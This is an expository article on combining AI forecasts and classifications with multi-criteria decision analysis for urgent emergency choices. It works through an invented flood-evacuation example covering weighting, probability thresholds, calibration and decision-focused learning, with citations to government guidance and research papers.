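# Combining AI forecasts with multi-criteria decision analysis in urgent, high-stakes choices

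## How forecasts and criteria are combined in a decision

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria, using stated weights or preference rules. People use it when the criteria conflict and share no common unit, such as lives and disruption. The British Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials, traces the underlying theory to work on rational choice in the 1940s and 1950s. It credits a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa with making that theory usable. Most applications since then have been to slow decisions, such as comparing sites for nuclear waste.

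In the first hours of an emergency, officials usually lack both time and facts. Machine-learning systems can quickly supply some of the facts, such as how far a river is likely to rise and which roads are already under water. The proposal is therefore to combine these systems with multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). The AI system estimates what will probably happen, MCDA compares the options using the criteria people care about, and a person accountable for the decision makes it.

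### What the models supply

A forecast is an estimate of an unknown or future fact, ideally given as a probability, such as a 30% chance that the river tops its banks by morning. A classification assigns a case to a category, such as "bridge impassable" or "urgent patient". Both contribute to what emergency managers call situational awareness, an up-to-date picture of what is happening, where, and how it may develop. *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications* (Djartov, 2025), a doctoral thesis about pilots who must divert to another airport, lists examples from earlier research. One model forecast monsoon river flows a day ahead, another predicted storm surges, and a third detected people in thermal images from aerial searches.

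To decide how to respond to a 30% chance of a flood, officials also need to estimate the consequences of each option, such as how many people would die in a flood if everyone had stayed at home, and how many if half the town were on the road. These estimates are separate from the flood forecast and often less certain. A river model may give a good flood probability without estimating how many residents will refuse to board an evacuation bus.

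If a classification such as "bridge passable" enters the analysis without its probability, a 95% chance that the bridge is passable counts the same as a 55% chance.

### A flood, with invented figures

An example with invented figures shows how the parts fit together. A river town faces a flood with probability $p$. Officials can evacuate now, stage buses at the edge of town and decide later, or keep everyone in place. They care about deaths and disruption, and they measure disruption in person-days (one person kept from normal life for one day).

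Evacuating now leads to one expected death whether or not the flood comes, since moving frail people at night is dangerous in itself, and to 30,000 person-days of disruption. Staging the buses uses up 6,000 person-days straight away. If the flood then comes, it brings 4 deaths and another 30,000 person-days. Staying in place costs nothing if the river holds, and 20 deaths and 50,000 person-days if it doesn't. Multiplying each flood outcome by its probability gives the expected figures:

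| Option | Expected deaths | Expected disruption (thousand person-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 1 | 30 |
| Stage buses, decide later | 4p | 6 + 30p |
| Stay in place | 20p | 50p |

This performance table has a row for each option and a column for each criterion. Each cell shows how well the option is expected to do on that criterion. The forecast enters the analysis here, through $p$, along with the estimates of each option's consequences.

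Sometimes the table alone settles part of the question. At $p = 0.3$, staging means 1.2 expected deaths and 15,000 person-days, and staying means 6 deaths and the same 15,000. Staging is better on one criterion and no worse on the other, so staying can drop out before anyone has stated a single weight. The Department for Communities and Local Government calls this dominance, and suggests one check before discarding the loser: does it have some advantage that no criterion records? (Perhaps people who stay can look after their animals.)

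The choice between evacuating and staging is harder. Compared with staging, evacuating now reduces expected deaths by 0.2 but adds 15,000 person-days. A better forecast would make both estimates more precise, but it could not determine whether the reduction in deaths justifies the additional person-days.

### From the table to a score

Settling this with MCDA requires two more inputs from people. The first is a value function for each criterion, which converts a raw outcome into a score from 0 to 1. In the flood example, both functions are straight lines. Twenty deaths score 0 and no deaths score 1, so 1.2 deaths score $1 - 1.2/20 = 0.94$. Similarly, 50,000 person-days of disruption score 0 and no disruption scores 1.

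Using a straight line to convert outcomes into scores is a judgement, because it makes the twentieth death count exactly as much as the first. Many scales are curved instead. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, gives an example in which raising a crisis service's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points on a hundred-point scale, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. To find the curve, an analyst asks people which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best, then repeats the question for each half. People only have to say when two improvements seem equally good.

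The next step is to give each criterion a weight, which is the importance of moving from its worst to its best level, relative to the other criteria. It is easy to confuse this with how important the criterion sounds. The British government's guidance note *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters enormously to them, but if every car on their list is about equally safe, it should carry little weight in this choice.

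The standard remedy is swing weighting. Officials imagine the worst level on both criteria, 20 deaths and 50,000 person-days of disruption, and choose which they would rather reduce to zero. Suppose they choose deaths and give that reduction, or swing, 100 points. They then judge the swing in disruption to be worth a quarter as much, or 25 points. Dividing each score by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.8 for deaths and 0.2 for disruption.

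Those weights imply an exchange rate between deaths and person-days. Avoiding 20 deaths is worth four times as much as avoiding 50,000 person-days, so each death counts as 10,000 person-days. Working out this figure is useful because an official can challenge it much more easily than a weight of 0.8. The figure also depends on the ends of the scales. If the death scale had started at 10 instead of 20 and the weights had stayed the same, each death would have counted as 20,000 person-days, even though no one had decided to change its value.

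The usual way to combine values and weights is to multiply and add. In the notation of Geldermann, Bertsch and colleagues, in *Multi-criteria Decision Support and Evaluation of Strategies for Nuclear Remediation Management*, the total score of an option $x$ is

$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i v_i(x)$$

where $v_i(x)$ is the option's value on criterion $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. At $p = 0.3$ the flood example comes out like this:

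| Option | Deaths | Value | Disruption (thousand person-days) | Value | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 1 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Stage buses, decide later | 1.2 | 0.94 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.892 |
| Stay in place | 6 | 0.70 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Staging has the highest score, 0.052 above evacuation, which at the stated exchange rate is equivalent to 1.3 deaths or 13,000 person-days. Differences between scores can be interpreted this way, but ratios can't because the zero point is arbitrary, so staging is not "6% better". Under this forecast, evacuation would avert 0.2 more deaths than staging but add 15,000 person-days, or 75,000 for each death averted. Preferring evacuation would therefore require counting a death as more than 75,000 person-days, compared with the 10,000 that the officials chose.

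The formula holds only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that how people trade off some criteria does not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose the officials add a third criterion, whether the hospital keeps its power. One official might accept a lot of disruption to prevent a death if the hospital is running, but much less if it isn't, because displaced people would then have nowhere to go for treatment. No fixed pair of weights can represent that view. The Government Analysis Function suggests listening for the words "it depends" to detect this problem. When people hesitate in this way, it advises redefining the criteria, which is usually simpler than using a more complicated formula.

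People accept a formula that needs such a condition mostly because it is easy to follow. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026) quotes the decision analysts Valerie Belton and Theodor Stewart, who argue that decision makers from different backgrounds understand adding most easily, and that it restricts their preferences only slightly more than elaborate alternatives do. Ease of understanding matters a lot in an emergency, and a mayor can check the sum in the table above by hand.

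A more basic objection is to adding scores at all, because a sum lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad result on another. Some people will not accept that any amount of convenience makes up for a death. Analysts can partly meet this objection by rejecting every option that falls below some minimum before they compute anything. The Department for Communities and Local Government also makes the fair point that nearly every decision implies weights, even when nobody has stated them. An official who stages the buses at $p = 0.3$ has implicitly refused to give up 75,000 person-days for each death averted.

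### Other members of the family

The additive score comes from multi-attribute value theory (MAVT), which scores outcomes as though they were certain. Multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT) also accounts for probabilities and the decision maker's attitude to risk. Hiete, Bertsch and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation strategies for nuclear and radiological emergency and post-accident management*, preferred MAVT, the simpler theory, for RODOS, a European support system for nuclear emergencies, partly because probability distributions for such rare events are hard to establish. The flood example uses probabilities only to calculate average outcomes, then scores those averages as though they were certain. It therefore gives the same score to a certain loss of six lives and a 30% chance of losing twenty, which many people would not regard as equal.

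Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP) asks people to compare criteria, and then options, two at a time on a nine-point scale. It uses their answers to calculate weights for the criteria and scores for the options. Because the comparisons overlap, an analyst can check whether they are consistent. TOPSIS (the Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) ranks options by how close they are to an imaginary option that is best on every criterion and how far they are from one that is worst on every criterion. Researchers often combine the two methods. In *Utilization of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Emergency Management*, Caylor and Hammell applied both to COVID-19 cases in counties of three American states.

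Outranking methods, which began in France in the 1960s with the ELECTRE family, compare options in pairs instead of adding up each option's scores into a single total. One option outranks another if it does at least as well on enough of the weighted criteria and is not drastically worse on any. Two options can also be incomparable, which is impossible with a weighted sum.

Different methods can rank the options in the same table differently. Some are also prone to rank reversal, which *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) describes as a change in the order of options when the set of options changes.

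### Who does what

Djartov states the proposed division of labour most directly. AI methods mainly provide forecasts and classifications in the information phase, while multi-criteria methods help people structure and weigh the alternatives in the evaluation and choice phase. In the flood town, models would fill in the performance table, and the responsible officials would choose the criteria, value functions and weights. The additive formula would then rank the three options, and a person, such as the mayor, would decide.

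*Integration Modes Between MCDM Methods and Machine Learning Algorithms*, a classification from January 2026, distinguishes five ways researchers combine machine learning with multi-criteria methods. The flood town example matches the one in which machine learning comes first and its output goes into a multi-criteria method. In others, researchers reverse the order, merge the two into a hybrid, or compare their performance.

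Apart from the use of AI, little in this division of roles is new. The Department for Communities and Local Government already recommended that people supply the inputs they are best placed to supply and leave the combining to computers. It also allowed the decision-making body to delegate the measurement of performance to outside experts. The Government Analysis Function separates the roles more strictly. Subject matter experts assess how well each option would perform and should express no preferences while doing so, and a separate group, the "decision stakeholders", supplies the preferences. In the new proposal, the AI system takes the role of the subject matter expert, so it too should assess the options without expressing preferences.

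Software has already supplied forecasts for multi-criteria decisions, at least in planning exercises. *Facilitating the Decision-Making Process After a Nuclear Accident*, by van Asselt, Twenhöfel and colleagues, used a hypothetical release of radioactivity over a Dutch town. A simulation model called ERMIN2 calculated the health effects, waste and costs of eight clean-up strategies, and panels of officials and experts discussed the criteria. The panels also wanted to include subjective criteria, for which there were no simulated values, so the Dutch participants scored each strategy on these from 0 to 10.

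A rating of 7 out of 10 mixes an estimate of what will happen with a judgment of how good or bad that would be, which is why the Government Analysis Function regards direct rating as the less rigorous technique. A model that returns "severe disruption" instead of a number of person-days also mixes the two, because someone, probably not the mayor, has already decided what counts as severe.

A system can also openly go beyond forecasting by recommending an action. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support in medical emergencies, notes that earlier research on people working with AI under time pressure concentrated on recommendations, and points to other kinds of help, such as advice on which information to obtain first. Djartov describes forecasting and weighing criteria as complementary roles, but he also trains models to rank diversion airports directly, using synthetic emergencies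 labelled by scoring functions that incorporate expert knowledge. The pilot still decides, but the trained model now weighs the criteria against one another. Djartov's reason is that a crew with an engine fire has no time to compare criteria in pairs.

The mayor makes the final decision, and she doesn't have to choose the option with the top score. The Department for Communities and Local Government treats the choice as a separate stage because no formal technique can include every judgement that bears on it, and it gives political effects as one example. A total score shows what follows from the preferences people stated earlier, applied consistently to the criteria they listed. If the mayor knows that the only road out passes a chemical works, and no criterion covers that, she has good grounds to overrule the ranking.

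### What there is no time for

Stating preferences properly takes hours at best. It is usually done in a decision conference, a workshop where a facilitator helps participants agree on scores and weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* advises setting aside at least half a day for all but the simplest conferences. Before that, someone has to draft the criteria and check them with the people concerned. Hiete and colleagues conclude that MCDA can be used only for the longer-term side of emergency management, because drawing out preferences and discussing results take time. In the first phase of a nuclear accident, officials instead act on prepared plans and dose thresholds. Van Asselt and colleagues place MCDA's main use in the later "transition phase", which can last from weeks to years.

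Urgency affects consultation most. Geldermann and colleagues define stakeholders as people who share the impacts of a decision, or believe that they do, and who therefore claim a right to be heard. In the flood town, that is nearly everyone. With six hours' warning, nobody can ask them how much disruption they would accept to prevent a death, and any weights the mayor chooses on the spot reflect only the mayor's judgment. There is also no time for the "it depends" test, which requires an unhurried conversation in which people can hesitate.

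The arithmetic, by contrast, is quick. Suppose new readings from upstream raise the flood probability from 0.3 to 0.6. Under staging, expected deaths rise to 2.4 and disruption to 24,000 person-days, so the score falls from 0.892 to 0.808. The score for staying in place falls to 0.40. Evacuation stays at 0.84 because none of its figures depends on the flood, and it now ranks first. The update requires multiplying six values by their weights, and a computer connected to the river gauges could repeat it every minute.

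For the method to help in the first hours, people must agree on the criteria, value functions and weights before the river rises, so that only the table changes afterwards. The Government Analysis Function notes that analysts sometimes finish the whole model, weights included, before they look at any options, for instance when a public body sets out how it will judge bids for a contract. The scales must then have fixed ends, here 20 deaths and 50,000 person-days. If "worst" meant the worst option currently in the table, it would stand for 6 deaths at $p = 0.3$ and 12 at $p = 0.6$, and a weight of 0.8 would mean something different each time the forecast changed.

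Weights agreed in advance may still be wrong for the actual emergency. The officials settled on 10,000 person-days per death without time pressure, perhaps a year earlier, for a hypothetical flood. A mayor who no longer believes that figure on the night of a real flood can change it in seconds, but without the discussion that gave the original its authority.

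## Theory: when probabilities and values can be kept apart

In the flood town, a river model supplies the probability and officials supply the weights, and the two can be produced largely independently. Decision theory explains why this can be safe and under what conditions, some of which are hard to meet in an emergency.

### Why two parties can share a decision

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. For each option, one lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of having taken that option in it, and adds up the products:

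$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an option, $s$ is a state, $P(s)$ is the probability of that state, and $U(a,s)$ is a number for how good the result of $a$ would be in $s$. Because $P$ and $U$ are separate, a hydrologist can revise $P$ without deciding what a life is worth, and a mayor who knows no hydrology can revise $U$.

The town has two states to consider. With a weight of 0.8 on lives, the options score as follows:

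| Option | Score if the flood comes | Score if the river holds |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Stage buses, decide later | 0.696 | 0.976 |
| Stay in place | 0 | 1 |

At $p = 0.45$, staging has an expected score of $0.45 \times 0.696 + 0.55 \times 0.976 = 0.850$. (With straight-line value functions, it makes no difference whether one averages the outcomes before scoring them or afterwards.)

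These scores mix predictions with value judgments. The 0.696 for staging in a flood depends on an estimate of what would happen (4 deaths and 36,000 person-days of disruption) and a judgment of how bad that would be. Only the judgment has to come from the officials.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a slightly different division, between prediction and judgement. In their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) and several papers, they treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, and argue that this mainly makes judgement more valuable. By judgement they mean working out the payoff of each action in each state. "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity" (2018) models a choice between a safe action, whose payoff is the same in every state, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state. Evacuating is the safe action, since it scores 0.84 either way, and staging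 is the risky one. Judgement takes effort because someone has to think through each state separately. As long as judgement isn't too difficult, better prediction makes that effort more worthwhile, because knowing what staging is worth in a flood helps more when a forecast can show that a flood is likely.

This is a problem in emergencies, because easier prediction increases the demand for judgement, which officials have no time to produce. The economists' distinction also treats the four deaths as a matter of judgement, because they are part of the payoff, but how many people die if the buses leave late is a question of fact. The line between facts and values seems more useful than the line between states and payoffs for deciding who should be responsible for what.

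### How certain a forecast must be

The weights determine how likely a flood must be before evacuation becomes the better option. Let $w$ be the weight on lives, so that disruption gets $1 - w$. Evacuating scores

$$0.95w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.55w$$

and staging scores

$$w(1 - 0.2p) + (1-w)(0.88 - 0.6p) = 0.88 + 0.12w - (0.6 - 0.4w)p$$

Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives the switching threshold, the forecast probability at which the preferred option changes:

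$$p = \frac{0.48 - 0.43w}{0.6 - 0.4w}$$

The same steps give a lower threshold, at which staging overtakes staying in place.

| Weight on lives | Person-days that count as much as one death | Staging beats staying above | Evacuating beats staging above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3,750 | 0.075 | 0.617 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.486 |
| 0.9 | 22,500 | 0.016 | 0.388 |

The officials chose a trade-off of 10,000 person-days per death, and the threshold of 0.486 followed from that and the consequence estimates. On a night with a 45% chance of flooding, an official with a weight of 0.9 would evacuate and one with a weight of 0.8 would stage the buses, even if they agreed on everything about the river. A better forecast would end their disagreement only if it moved the probability out of the range between their thresholds.

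An official who cared only about lives would not evacuate if $p$ were below 0.25, because evacuation would lead to one expected death and staging to $4p$. An official who cared only about disruption would evacuate if $p$ were above 0.8. Below 0.25 or above 0.8, the choice between evacuating and staging doesn't depend on the weights, so the officials don't need to agree on them.

Doctors face the same calculation when they choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, give the general formula, which they trace to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. If $A$ is the milder option, $B$ is the more drastic one, and 1 and 0 stand for the event happening or not, then the threshold is

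$$p^{\#} = \frac{U(A,0)-U(B,0)}{[U(A,0)-U(B,0)]+[U(B,1)-U(A,1)]}$$

The numerator is the loss from acting drastically when the event does not happen. The other bracket in the denominator is the loss from failing to act when it does. In the town, these losses are 0.136 and 0.144, which again gives $0.136/0.280 = 0.486$.

The thresholds here are near a half only because of the invented figures. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 0.0166. By the formula, this threshold makes sense if failing to treat someone who will develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating someone who won't.

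### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Many systems give users a label instead of a probability. Suppose the town's flood model raises an alarm whenever the flood probability $p$ reaches 0.5. At $p = 0.45$ its output is "no flood". If analysts then set $p$ to 0, staying in place scores 1, staging 0.976 and evacuating 0.84, so staying ranks first. With $p = 0.45$, staging scores 0.850, evacuating 0.840 and staying 0.55. Relying on the label therefore leads to the worst option, staying, with 9 expected deaths instead of 1.8 under staging.

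The cut-off of 0.5 contains a value judgement, because it is right only if a missed event and a false alarm are equally bad. A programmer may have chosen it by accepting a default. Dominitz and Manski criticise conventional cut-offs of this kind. They also criticise the common practice of training classifiers to make as few errors as possible, because it ignores how bad each error is.

Moving the alarm to 0.486 wouldn't solve the problem, because the town has three options and therefore two thresholds, and one cut-off can't serve both. Officials who treat the label as certain will also never stage the buses, whatever weight below 1 they put on lives, because evacuating is better if a flood is certain and staying is better if it is impossible. Staging is worth considering only because nobody knows whether there will be a flood, and the label doesn't show that uncertainty.

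### What the forecasts have to be like

The ideal forecast is the true probability of the event given everything the model can observe. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, show that this forecast is best for every utility function. A weather service with this forecast could serve the whole public without asking how anyone planned to use it.

Theorists often ask for forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 45% chance happen 45% of the time. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) set out two guarantees that calibration gives to people who act on the forecasts, whatever their values. First, their loss is, on average, what the forecasts led them to expect. Second, no rule for reinterpreting the stated probabilities would have served them better than taking the probabilities at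 face value. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) credits a version of this result to Foster and Vohra in 1998.

Suppose instead that floods followed 60% of the town's 45% forecasts. The officials would still stage the buses on those nights, even though evacuating would be better, by 0.840 to 0.808. An official who noticed the pattern could do better by treating a 45% forecast as 60%, a correction that calibrated forecasts make unnecessary.

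Calibration is still a modest requirement. If one flood alert in ten ends in a flood, a model that gives a 10% probability at every alert is perfectly calibrated. The officials would stage the buses each time, resulting in an average of 0.4 deaths and 9,000 person-days per alert. With a perfect forecast, they would evacuate before the floods and otherwise do nothing, for an average of 0.1 deaths and 3,000 person-days. The officials make the best possible use of the calibrated forecast, but the results are much worse than with a perfect one because it doesn't distinguish alerts that end in floods from those that don't.

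Calibration is also difficult to check. Testing whether 45% forecasts come true 45% of the time requires many such forecasts, and Gibbs and Tibshirani point out that this is possible only if the model issues few distinct values. Gopalan and colleagues note that when forecasts can take any value, no finite sample is enough to estimate the usual measure of calibration error. A town with one serious flood every decade has far too few cases of its own, so it has to rely on a record pooled from many rivers, and a model can be right on average across those rivers while being badly wrong about one.

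A second problem arises when the value functions are curved. Suppose the officials think large losses of life are disproportionately bad, and score $d$ deaths as $1 - (d/20)^2$. At $p = 0.3$, staying in place has a 70% chance of no deaths, which scores 1, and a 30% chance of 20 deaths, which scores 0, so its expected value is 0.70. Putting the expected number of deaths, 6, into the formula gives 0.91, which is too high. With a curved value function, the officials therefore need the probabilities of the different outcomes, not just the average. Liu (2026) makes the general point in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that nonlinear objectives usually require estimating the full distribution.

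A single number is sometimes enough, but the right number depends on the decision-maker's values. Liu uses the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much stock to order before knowing the demand. If each unit costs $c$ to order and each lost sale costs $k$, the best order is the level that demand stays below with probability $(k-c)/k$. The same rule applies to a town preparing shelter beds. If turning a person away is 4 times as bad as preparing a bed, the town should prepare for the 75th percentile of demand, and if it is 10 times as bad, for the 90th. A forecaster who gives officials only an "expected demand" figure has in effect chosen this ratio for them.

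Officials also need a forecast of what would happen under each option, but the historical record usually shows only what happened under the option chosen. Suppose the region has always evacuated before severe floods, so its records show about one death in each. A model trained on those records will correctly predict about one death per severe flood. If an analyst enters that figure in the row for staying in place, where the true figure is 20, staying scores 0.892 at $p = 0.45$ and moves to the top of the ranking. The model could be accurate and perfectly calibrated on past data and still lead to a disaster, because its accuracy depends on the evacuations continuing.

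Data of this kind are common. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2019 to 2024, describes an evacuation traffic model trained on ordinary traffic. The model may transfer, but its training data did not include a whole town leaving by the same road. The survey also concludes that most machine-learning and simulation studies of evacuation evaluate what happens and give little systematic guidance on what to do. The nuclear emergency system RODOS is designed to address this problem. Geldermann and colleagues describe one group of modules that forecasts the contamination and a separate group that simulates each possible countermeasure, checks whether it is feasible and estimates its benefits.

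In some emergencies, the chosen option also changes the probability of the event. Dominitz and Manski assume it doesn't, because treatment in their model affects how severe the illness is, not whether the patient has it. The assumption holds for evacuation, since moving people doesn't affect the river. It fails if one option is to open a floodgate upstream, and then each option needs its own $p$.

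The table must also include every outcome that matters. If staging the buses takes the only spare vehicles in the region, a town downstream may have none. No weight on deaths in the first town will account for deaths in the second, and a more accurate river forecast won't show that they were left out. Deciding what to forecast is therefore partly a value judgement, made before any modelling. The modellers need to know which outcomes the officials care about, but not the weights they give them.

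### Training the forecaster on the decision

Dominitz and Manski prove that, in a choice between two treatments, forecasts and values can be kept apart without loss if the model is correctly specified and data are unlimited. A researcher can then estimate the probabilities without knowing how they will be used, and each decision maker can apply their own threshold. Dominitz and Manski call this "costless separation", but they think correct specification is rarely credible. A misspecified model can't represent the true pattern however much data it receives, and choosing the model and the threshold together then sometimes gives better decisions than choosing one after the other.

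Decision-focused learning takes this idea further by training a model to produce predictions that lead to good decisions, rather than predictions that are as close as possible to what happened. Liu gives the example of a traveller choosing between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions. A line fitted in the usual way matches the data well overall, but it makes the traveller switch roads when conditions reach 4 on the scale, instead of about 1, where the switch should happen. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses the cost of 1 in nearly the right place, so it produces nearly optimal choices. Ordinary training also tries to reduce errors far from the switching point, even though they do no harm to the decision.

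The method works through past cases one at a time. The model predicts the costs, an optimiser picks the best decision for the predicted costs, and the training program then works out what that decision would have cost in reality. If $c$ stands for the true costs, $\hat{c}$ for the predicted ones and $a^*(\cdot)$ for the best decision given a set of costs, the loss is

$$c^\top a^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top a^*(c)$$

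This is the regret, meaning how much worse the outcome is when the decision is based on the prediction instead of the truth. It is difficult to minimise directly because training usually relies on small changes to the model that gradually reduce the loss. A small change in a forecast rarely changes the decision, so the regret stays the same and then suddenly jumps. Much of the research consists of finding smoother substitutes. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026), for example, starts from the ordinary prediction error and removes the part that makes no difference to the decision.

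Sun, Hults and Xu (2025) tested the approach in *Decision-focused Sensing and Forecasting for Adaptive and Rapid Flood Response*, using a simulation of the March 2019 flood at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Their system chose where to put four water sensors, estimated flood depths from the readings, and assigned 3,200 evacuees to routes leading to four shelters. Its evacuation cost was 9.37% below that of the best alternative. This comparison isn't entirely fair to separate forecasting, because the alternatives estimated flood depths with simple interpolation, while the new system used a neural network. In a better test, Sun and colleagues trained the same system on forecast error instead of decision cost. Its forecasts then had low error, but its evacuation cost was substantially higher.

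In *Global-Decision-Focused Neural ODEs for Proactive Grid Resilience Management*, Chen, Fioretto and colleagues (2025) used forecasts of power cuts to choose where to bury power lines. They trained their model on one of the snowstorms that hit Massachusetts in 2018 and tested it on the next. Compared with ordinary training, decision-focused training cut regret from 112.1 to 94.5 but raised the forecasts' squared error by 41%, from 117.4 thousand to 165.6 thousand. The decisions improved even though the forecasts got worse, as the theory predicts, but one test storm is thin evidence.

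The gain from decision-focused training doesn't always require giving up forecast accuracy. In a synthetic test of where to send mobile generators, Chen and colleagues varied how much the training also penalised forecast error. Training on the decision alone only slightly reduced regret, from 155.8 with ordinary training to 153.0, while the best mixture of the two reduced it to 135.7. Liu warns that when a model is correctly specified, decision-focused training can learn less efficiently than ordinary training because it discards much of the information in the data.

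### Weights inside the forecast

The objection to this is that the forecast is no longer neutral between different people's values. Chen and colleagues say their method can deliberately raise the predicted outages for high-risk or critical areas so that help arrives earlier, which a utility might welcome. But the measure they minimised averages over places rather than customers, so a customer's hour without power counts for more in a small town than in a large one. That may be defensible, but an engineer reading the outage forecast cannot tell that it depends on such a choice.

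The flood system contains similar judgements. It minimises travel cost plus a penalty for each person assigned to a shelter beyond its capacity. Sun and colleagues, not emergency officials, set the size of that penalty, and therefore how much extra travel to accept to avoid overfilling a shelter by one person. The trained system overfilled the shelters by about one person on average because doing so lowered the total. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation and describe ways to enforce the capacity strictly, at a higher evacuation cost.

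The flood town shows how changing the weights after a model is trained can lead to the wrong decision. With a weight of 0.8 on lives, the officials stage the buses at every probability from 0.033 to 0.486. A model trained for that weight could report 0.3 whenever the true probability is in that range, with no effect on its regret. If a new mayor then raises the weight to 0.9, the threshold for evacuating falls to 0.388. On a night when the true probability is 0.45, she should evacuate, but the model trained for the old weight still reports 0.3, so she stages the buses. Sensitivity analysis, which checks how far a weight or forecast can move before the preferred option changes, would mislead her too, because 0.3 looks far from the threshold.

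Real models may not collapse their forecasts this completely, but they show the same tendency. Liu shows that multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number leaves the decision loss unchanged, so decision-focused training by itself does not teach a model to get the overall scale right. *DFF* (2025), which proposes a way to limit the problem, warns that the resulting predictions tend to be biased and can lose their physical meaning. A predicted flood depth that no longer represents an actual depth of water is of little use to an official who wants to check it against a gauge.

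Some newer methods relax the assumption of one fixed objective. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) lets the objective change over time and tests its algorithms on a problem of packing items under a weight limit. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains on the worst cases of regret, whereas most earlier methods minimise average regret. This could suit emergencies, but the modeller then chooses the attitude to risk as well as the weights.

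A different line of research tries to get good decisions out of imperfect models without fixing the values in advance. Theorists call a model an omnipredictor if one round of training makes it competitive for a whole family of losses. As *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) explains, users can apply it to any loss in the family "without any further learning". Gibbs and Tibshirani find that this doesn't require far more data than training for a single user. For yes-or-no events, the best methods learn at nearly the same rate as the best possible method for a single loss. However, the guarantee is relative to the best predictor in some limited class. They also describe predicting several quantities at once as considerably harder, so the result covers the flood probability but not the rest of the performance table.

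Decision-focused learning seems reasonable where one body owns both the model and the objective, and the objective is settled, as when a utility positions its own generators. A mayor who may have to defend or change the weights is better off with calibrated probabilities, even if average performance is somewhat worse. She can still use one idea from decision-focused learning, Liu's recommendation to collect data near the point where the decision changes. In the town, the choice between evacuating and staging depends on the weights only when the probability is between 0.25 and 0.8, so extra gauges and calibration checks would help most in that range. The modellers can work on it without knowing which weight the mayor will choose.

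## Theory: inputs that differ in kind or change quickly

So far, the flood town example has used a single probability and a complete set of consequence estimates. In practice, the officials would have a gauge reading in metres, a probability from a model, a range from an engineer, a label from an image classifier, a police officer's opinion that the main road is "fairly slow", and several hundred messages from residents. Some cells of the performance table would be empty, and others would contain information that was hours old.

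*Application of Multiple-Criteria Decision-Making Technology in Emergency Decision-Making* (Li, Sun and Fei, 2025) reviews 135 papers from 2020 to 2024 and sorts the difficulties of emergency decision-making into four groups. Uncertainty means that information is vague, random or incomplete. Heterogeneity means that it comes in different forms, or from places and people with different needs. Dynamicity means that the situation changes while people are deciding. Interaction means that agencies, resources or criteria (such as deaths and the hospital's power supply) depend on one another.

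### Putting unlike inputs in one table

The weighted sum needs one number in every cell, so someone has to supply it when the source gave something else. Suppose an engineer said to expect "between 2 and 6" deaths if the flood comes while the buses are waiting, and an analyst wrote down the midpoint, which became the town's figure of 4. At $p = 0.45$, evacuating scores 0.840, while staging scores 0.886 if the true figure is 2 and 0.814 if it is 6, so either option could score higher within the engineer's range. Using the midpoint favours staging, although the engineer never said that 4 was likelier than 5. It would be better to calculate the break-even figure, about 4.6 deaths, and ask her whether her best estimate is above or below it.

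Probability distributions are the natural choice for anyone who accepts the expected-utility rule. The engineer assigns probabilities to the values from 2 to 6. Because the town's value functions are straight lines, only the average affects the expected scores. Staging scores 0.850 if the average is 4, but if the average is 5 it scores 0.832 and falls behind evacuation. Analysts can turn a classifier's "passable" into a probability that the bridge is passable by checking how often the classifier was right about similar images. This approach assumes that people can put probabilities on things they have rarely seen, and someone still has to decide how many hours "fairly slow" means. However, it lets the town later compare its probabilities with what happened.

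Fuzzy numbers represent vague words by giving each value a degree of membership from 0 to 1. "Severe disruption" might have membership 0 at 20,000 person-days, rise to 1 at 30,000 and fall back to 0 at 40,000. Membership of 0.5 at 25,000 means that the word half fits, not that there is a 50% chance of anything. Analysts carry these triangular fuzzy numbers through the weighted sum and usually convert the result back into a single number. Zhang (2024) warns in a doctoral thesis, *Emergency Early Warning and Decision Making under Uncertainty*, that this last step can lose important information. For example, a triangle from 10,000 to 50,000 and one from 28,000 to 32,000 both reduce to 30,000 if they peak there. The approach also assumes that the experts mean the same thing by "severe", and no record of past floods could show that a membership of 0.5 was wrong.

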